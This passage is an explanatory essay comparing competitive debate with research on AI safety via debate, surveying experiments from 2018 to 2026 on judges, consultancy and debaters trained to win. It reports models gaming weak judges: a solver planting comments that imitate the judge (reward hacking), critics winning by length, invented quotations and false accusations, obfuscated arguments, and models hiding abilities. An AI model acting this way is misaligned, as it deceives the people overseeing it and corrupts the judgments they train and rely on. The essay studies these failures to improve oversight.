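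The only experiment in the 2018 paper had no human participants. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, each claimed it was a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent if the liar could choose later. Policy debaters who keep conditional positions have the same freedom. Moving second also helped a debater, as speaking last seems to do at Worlds.

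### People in place of machines

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed studying debates between people first, because language models could not yet sustain a debate. It described debate as an amplifier of a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate could help a judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out, but if a judge welcomes claims that confirm a prejudice, the best strategy is to supply them. High school debaters do something similar when they look up a judge's paradigm before a round.

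Irving and Askell warned against picking debaters at random. Most people lie badly, so honest debaters might win only because their opponents had no practice at lying. They recommended training debaters and keeping those who won most often. Subject experts might not be good enough either, since many are used only to telling the truth. They named experts in law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions.

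The researchers also learned from their own informal debates. In one about theoretical computer science, a judge with no training in the field misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest debater had no way of knowing about the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the researchers let judges ask questions, and every judge identified the honest debater.

### The OpenAI debates of 2019

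A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 trying to make human debates reliable. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they mostly used short, tricky physics problems. In one, a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

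Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, so the team changed the rules.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the team added | Nearest counterpart in contest debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and repeated its best point | Each round covers one disputed claim from the round before | Abandoning a weak argument and returning to a stronger one |
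| Broke the problem down in a misleading way, so that true statements led to a wrong answer | Both sides make their own case and attack the other's, at the same time | A narrow definition of the motion, or a kritik that changes the question |
| Changed what a word meant depending on the attack | The opponent may question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate | Conditional positions |
| Made an argument too long for anyone to find the error | None | Spreading |

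Contest debate already had a partial remedy for the first tactic. The OpenAI judges struggled to remember which objections a debater had answered, and a flow records this. The team did look at policy debate for the second problem. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that policy debate is known for an imbalance between attacking and defending.

Counting primes shows how the third tactic works. Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, arguing that three are no greater than 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the second count is wrong. The debater can use whichever meaning suits the latest objection. In a physics debate, a word like "displacement" can have several reasonable meanings, and the opponent has only 250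 characters to explain the trick.

Under the new rule, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment it made the claim, which meaning it intended. The copy has not seen the objection that follows, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids it. In policy debate, a student under cross-examination has heard everything said so far. Copying a debater is easy with an AI system but not with a person. One option the team proposed for human debaters was to keep each debater's partner out of the room and ask the partner the same question, but it had not tried this.

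The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, and judges can treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it. This resembles the policy debate rule that a dropped argument counts as conceded, but it has a justification that policy debate lacks, because an honest opponent who knew a claim was false and had the chance to object would have done so. The failure to object is therefore evidence that the claim is true, whereas students in a policy round often drop arguments only because they run out of time.

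### Obfuscated arguments

The justification also fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and colleagues had already identified this weakness, and Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem in a follow-up post, *Debate update*. According to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix.

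In the nuclear round, the negative might present a 100-step economic model that runs from loan guarantees through interest rates and steel prices to higher coal use. One step is wrong, but each looks reasonable, so the affirmative can't tell which one it is, even though it is sure the conclusion is false. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the negative. The affirmative can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a good argument.

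Spreading and obfuscation both exploit a judge who accepts whatever an opponent fails to refute. A policy debater with an extra ten minutes could usually answer a list of thin arguments, but a debater facing an obfuscated argument might search for hours without finding the flaw. If judges refused to credit any long argument, they would also reject true conclusions that have no short proof.

The team debated mostly among its own members and looked for failures instead of comparing judges' accuracy with a baseline, so its findings show that these tactics can work, but not how often. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up from 2024, explains that natural ways of dividing a question into smaller ones still run into the same problem.

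### Contest debaters with a known answer

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment at New York University that gave competitive debaters questions with known answers, which the 2014 study of expert and lay panels had lacked. The 19 people recruited to debate and judge included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Michael said in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the researchers had hired half the team.

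The questions came from a reading test about old science fiction stories, and each had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. They could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations, so judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions after every round, and they decided when to end the debate.

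In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard from one adviser, who had a 50 percent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The adviser got twice as much space as a single debater, so each round contained as much text as a round of debate.

Judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who gives 50 percent and stops at once scores −1. Giving the right answer 90 percent scores about −0.15, and giving it 10 percent scores about −3.3, so false confidence is expensive. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave their answer, which rewarded them for each gain in the judge's confidence, unlike a ballot. Irving and colleagues had warned that a losing debater who cares only about the win has a reason to gamble on misleading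 arguments, and had suggested graded scores as a possible remedy.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

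Debate between people gave the best results on every measure. Calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy, so 0.11 means they were off by about 11 percentage points. When judges of human debates were at least 95 percent confident, they were right 88 percent of the time. In consultancy, judges would have scored better by always answering 50 percent. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

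The 10-point advantage for human debate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues started the consultancies in June, after four months of debates, so judges had more practice with debate. The researchers adjusted for who was judging and got nearly the same result, but that doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

Earlier experiments with the same reading test found that debate did not help. Michael and colleagues point out that those debates ended after one or two turns, so nobody had to keep defending a claim, and that judges could skim the story themselves.

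### Old habits in new debates

Michael and colleagues illustrate what an opponent adds with two sessions on the same question. In the story, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favored any disturbance near the United States, and after one round the judge thought the wrong answer was 70 percent likely. The honest debater later quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished 99 percent sure of the right answer, partly because the other debater "hasn't contested any of it."

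In the consultancy, the adviser defended the wrong answer with the same line about disturbances. When the judge asked what an opponent would say, the adviser mentioned that the police arrested the Cubans, dismissed it as a "tough sell," and left out the planted invoice. After eleven rounds the judge chose the wrong answer but suspected that the adviser was hiding something.

The judge in the first session reasoned like a policy debate judge, treating an uncontested argument as a strong one. This worked because the silent debater had read the whole story and had a strong incentive to object. Michael and colleagues hope that with stronger debaters, such silence will be reliable proof that an argument is sound. Until then, they suggest, judges can require positive evidence, though this makes debate less powerful.

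Judges also usually voted against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. This sometimes hurt honest debaters, because they could misread the story, or their opponents could persuade the judge that they had lied. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

Participants also met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Dishonest consultants learned to deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, or to seem cooperative when a judge became suspicious. Judges learned to request specific passages and not to trust a consultant just for answering their questions. Debate coaches pass on winning tactics in the same way, but here the judges took part in the discussions and could adjust too.

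Judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 human debates. In 46 percent of these, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story. In 38 percent, the judge overlooked one of the honest debater's clear arguments, and in 25 percent the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. In 21 percent, the debaters did not respond properly to each other. So even trained debaters dropped arguments when they had plenty of time and only a few hundred words to answer.

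Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Such arguments were harder to build in their setting than in the physics debates, because a debater could refute a false claim about a story by quoting the right passage. The researchers also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. That is a serious possibility, because the experiment lasted about seven months, and policy and Lincoln-Douglas debaters took years of competition to develop spreading and tricks.

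The sessions with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released earlier that year, showed no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and engaged less with its opponent's arguments than the students did. It also lied poorly, since judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to debate but had not trained it to win, so its poor lying is weak evidence about how well models trained to win would lie.

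## AI models trained to win debates, 2023 to 2026

Since the New York University experiment, researchers have made models better at winning debates, either by training them on the results of their debates or by generating many arguments and keeping the ones a judge would find most convincing. The questions have known answers, so researchers can measure whether judges become more or less accurate as the debaters improve. If the debaters mainly learn technique, the judges' accuracy should not rise.

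### Training a solver and a critic

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write solutions to competition mathematics problems as a solver and to attack them as a critic. A smaller, weaker model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge never changed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

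They also trained the solver without a critic, and once with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge. The run with the checker gives a rough idea of the best possible result.

| Training method | Solver's best accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, model judge | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Solver and critic, model judge | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
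| Solver alone, answer checker | 77.3% | – |

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments written to look like the judge's. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

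With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts. The two-point gain in accuracy is small, but it lasted, which matters because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training. Part of the benefit may come from slower learning, since the debate runs adjusted the model in steps a quarter of the size and trained the solver on only half of each batch of examples.

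### What the critic learned

In early trials the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues concluded that models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for going over.

The critic had learned something like spreading without seeing a debate tournament. The word limit, like the contest rules that lasted, was easy to check. But a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

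Under the limits, the critic learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The standard instructions told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic with more combative instructions. The reward overrode the instructions, much as winning ballots outweighed the stated ideals of the Cross Examination Debate Association.

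The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge. The solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations, so replying helped even though neither side argued well.

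In a separate test, the critic learned from the correct answers. It became reasonably good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, which suggests that a debater who knows the truth may still be unable to get a judge to accept it.

Kenton and colleagues discuss another experiment from 2026 in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that the experiment's problems were too easy for the model. The solver could still improve because, even against a critic that attacks everything, it may lose least often when its answer is correct. Developers could then train a better solver with a judge whose verdicts were becoming less reliable, but they couldn't use those verdicts to decide whether a particular answer was right.

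### When the judge can see the whole problem

The mathematics judge had all the information it needed and only had to follow the reasoning. Kenton and other researchers had studied similar tasks in 2024, including mathematics, coding and logic, without training the debaters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a study of when a critic helps, Kenton's group found that debate helped less on these tasks than in experiments where the judge lacks a text.

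Five judges received programming problems or visual logic puzzles along with a stronger model's answer. In one condition, the solver argued for its answer without a critic. In the other, a critic said whether it agreed and why. The score below, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, so approving every answer earns a low score.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
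|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking after reading the critic's objection. It treated the objection as testimony to summarize, like a policy debate judge who decides only on the flow.

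Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that speeches after the first critique made no measurable difference. In the DeepMind experiment, a reply from the solver helped only when the judge was especially weak, so the value of longer debates may depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, made their debaters progressively better at winning. They did this in 2026 without training, by choosing among many samples. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results, and the researchers calculated how often the winning solution would be correct if the solver could pick the best of several.

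On programming problems without a critic, picking more selectively made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and logic problems but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, but the main tests used only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

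The critics in this experiment could not think privately before speaking. They often claimed to find several flaws, realized they were wrong, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had reason to doubt it. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater caught in one falsehood is supposed to lose, but here a similar reaction hurt critics who were eventually right.

### When only the debaters have the text

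Other experiments kept the New York University design, in which the debaters can read a story and the judge can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science fiction stories from the same reading test. Two copies of a model defended different answers for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. The software marked quotations that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

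To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each speech and had another model choose the one a judge would probably like best. This resembles a debater choosing arguments after reading a judge's paradigm. The table gives results for the most persuasive models.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

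A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time. The human figures come from 953 decisions by 21 judges in the final test. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, with ratings like those used in chess. They rated each debater twice, once on debates in which it defended the right answer (E_C) and once on debates in which it defended the wrong one (E_I). When a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings predict how often the judge will be right:

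judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(E_C − E_I)/400))

Suppose a model's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. The judge should then choose the right answer 64 percent of the time. If practice adds 200 points to both ratings, the gap is still 100 and accuracy stays at 64 percent. The model has become much more persuasive, but only through technique. If practice instead adds 200 points when the model argues for the right answer and 150 when it argues for the wrong one, the gap grows to 150 and accuracy rises to 70 percent.

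As debaters in the actual tournament became more persuasive, the gap grew and judges became more accurate. The opposite happened in consultancy, because extra persuasiveness helped advisers most when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers during their ordinary training, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

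Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by changing the debater's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Their model debated copies of itself about the stories and learned to prefer the speeches that did better. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reports that debate was the only method in which judges became significantly more accurate as the model grew stronger. The researchers also trained their judge to give well-calibrated probabilities, because about 90 percent of the time an earlier AI judge had believed whichever adviser was talking.

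Part of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from how researchers set up the comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges did worse in consultancy when researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser free to choose would often give the right answer, so Elasky and colleagues let their solver argue for its own answer.

### Which experiments resemble contest debate

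Contest debate looks more like the experiments with hidden stories than the ones with mathematics and programming. The organizers assign sides, the debaters have read sources that the judge usually hasn't, and a quotation can settle a dispute. In the mathematics and programming experiments, nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and the judge can in principle check everything.

But an honest debater has an easier job with the stories than in a tournament. Both debaters have the same short text, which contains the answer. The software checks every quotation, and each side gets the same number of words. A policy debater whose opponent reads from an unfamiliar article has none of these advantages. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work less well without verifiable evidence, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, much as a parliamentary debater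 can invent an example.

Anthropic (2023) planned debate experiments in which the judge would train extensively on questions with known answers and learn which norms of argument lead to accurate verdicts. Tournament judges, by contrast, seldom find out whether they voted for a false claim. Anthropic's judge would still evaluate the whole transcript, as a tournament judge does, instead of focusing on one disputed point as in the 2018 proposal. Anthropic expected this approach to be less brittle, but also expected some questions to take a great deal of effort to resolve.

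### Contest tactics in front of human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came close to testing technique directly. They based their debates on four detective stories with known culprits and borrowed the structure of contest formats, including Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, each in three speeches. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four tactics: framing the case early, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. The truthful side used each tactic in some debates, and the other side used it in the rest.

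Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, a tactic shifted votes by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one model judge, so they selected for tactics that work. They also told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead models to use them.

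Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side that had used a tactic. They had voted for that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants. Noticing a tactic may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about tactics after the vote, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This looks like the reverse of Worlds, where speaking last seems to be an advantage. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, and the truthful side went first in two of the four stories. The gap may exist because those two stories were easier to judge.

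People who cited physical evidence to explain their vote were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a checklist of evidence, logic and replies for judges to consider before voting.

Debate can still correct people's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who consulted a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6 percent is not far above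 the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Model judges often knew the answer before reading the debate. Reading it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining the votes of several human judges helped most when some votes counted for more than others, which brought accuracy to 65.3 percent. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. That is a reason to be careful about the Worlds practice of having judges confer until they agree.

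### Models against champion debaters

In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) present DeepDebater, a system that can take part in a complete two-against-two policy debate. It searches a very large collection of policy debate evidence, writes and revises its arguments, and delivers its speeches in a synthetic voice with an animated face. People can also step in for the system or debate against it.

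Expert coaches preferred the system's arguments, evidence and cases to those of human debaters. Their preference is a good test of whether the system can win tournaments, but it does not show that the system's claims are true. The system draws on evidence that debaters collected to win rounds, so it may favor arguments about unlikely disasters, as they do.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the human experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. The experts still lost after practicing against the AI that had beaten them.

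The researchers traced the advantage to how quickly the AI systems supplied large amounts of information. This resembles the advantage debaters get from spreading. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts could match it.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, but not whether their new opinions were more accurate. The conversations were also closer to consultancy than to debate, because there was no opposing debater to point out mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive a model can be without an opponent. It doesn't test whether a debate would reach the truth.

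*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared true and false claims in conversations. When people were unsure of the answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive than truths only to people who already felt confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped models, which may mean that truth becomes less of an advantage as persuaders improve.

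On questions of opinion, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more convincingly for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the advantage favors the truth only when the model's beliefs are correct, because a model that has learned a false claim could argue for it just as sincerely.

### Making long arguments less useful

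Word limits keep debaters from winning by length, and verified quotations keep them from inventing evidence. Debaters can still quote a real sentence out of context, and these measures do little about obfuscated arguments, in which one step of a long argument is wrong and neither side can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a method for that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true and doesn't have to find the error.

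1. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the debaters repeat the process until the judge can check a claim directly. Both can earn rewards in every round.

In the invented nuclear round, the affirmative, as the estimator, can respond to the negative's 100-step economic model by giving each step a 99 percent chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole chain then has only about a 37 percent chance of holding (0.99 to the 100th power).

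The negative has to pick a step and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If it can't tell the bad step from the good ones, it can only guess, and an estimate of 99 percent is correct on average. If it can tell, an estimator of similar ability should be able to learn to do the same and lower its estimate for that step. The negative could hide another error in the next round by splitting its chosen step into 100 more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the estimator's probabilities would then be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims in each round, or one in 10,000 with 100 claims.

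The method also weakens long arguments for true claims. If an honest prover's conclusion depends on 100 slightly uncertain steps, that conclusion gets a low probability, so the prover needs an argument that survives small doubts about each step. Some true claims may have no such argument. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that debaters play well, which training may not achieve.

### What a safety argument based on debate still lacks

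In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched how a developer might use debate to build a safety case, here a structured argument that an AI system is honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the case depends on the judge's verdicts being a trustworthy guide for training, and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

The DeepMind researchers tested whether training had converged, meaning that neither debater could easily improve its strategy, by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. After about 40 percent of training, neither side was clearly improving against the other. But the solver's accuracy had also stopped rising, and was still below the level reached with the answer checker. Debaters can therefore stop improving against each other before they have learned everything the judge should reward.

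Exploration means that the model tries enough different behavior during training to discover the honest strategy. A model gets no reward for an argument it never makes, and a model that is deliberately hiding its abilities might avoid making it. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often. They left tests of models that have learned to deceive, rather than been told to, for future work.

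For the verdicts to be trustworthy, the judge must also be reliable on the questions that developers care about. The experiments that made debaters better at winning used questions whose answers researchers could check. Developers would most need debate on questions without such answers, for example when judging open-ended research or weighing competing values, as in deciding whether a government should expand nuclear power. Kenton and colleagues expect a model judge to have more trouble telling plausible arguments from sound ones on these questions.
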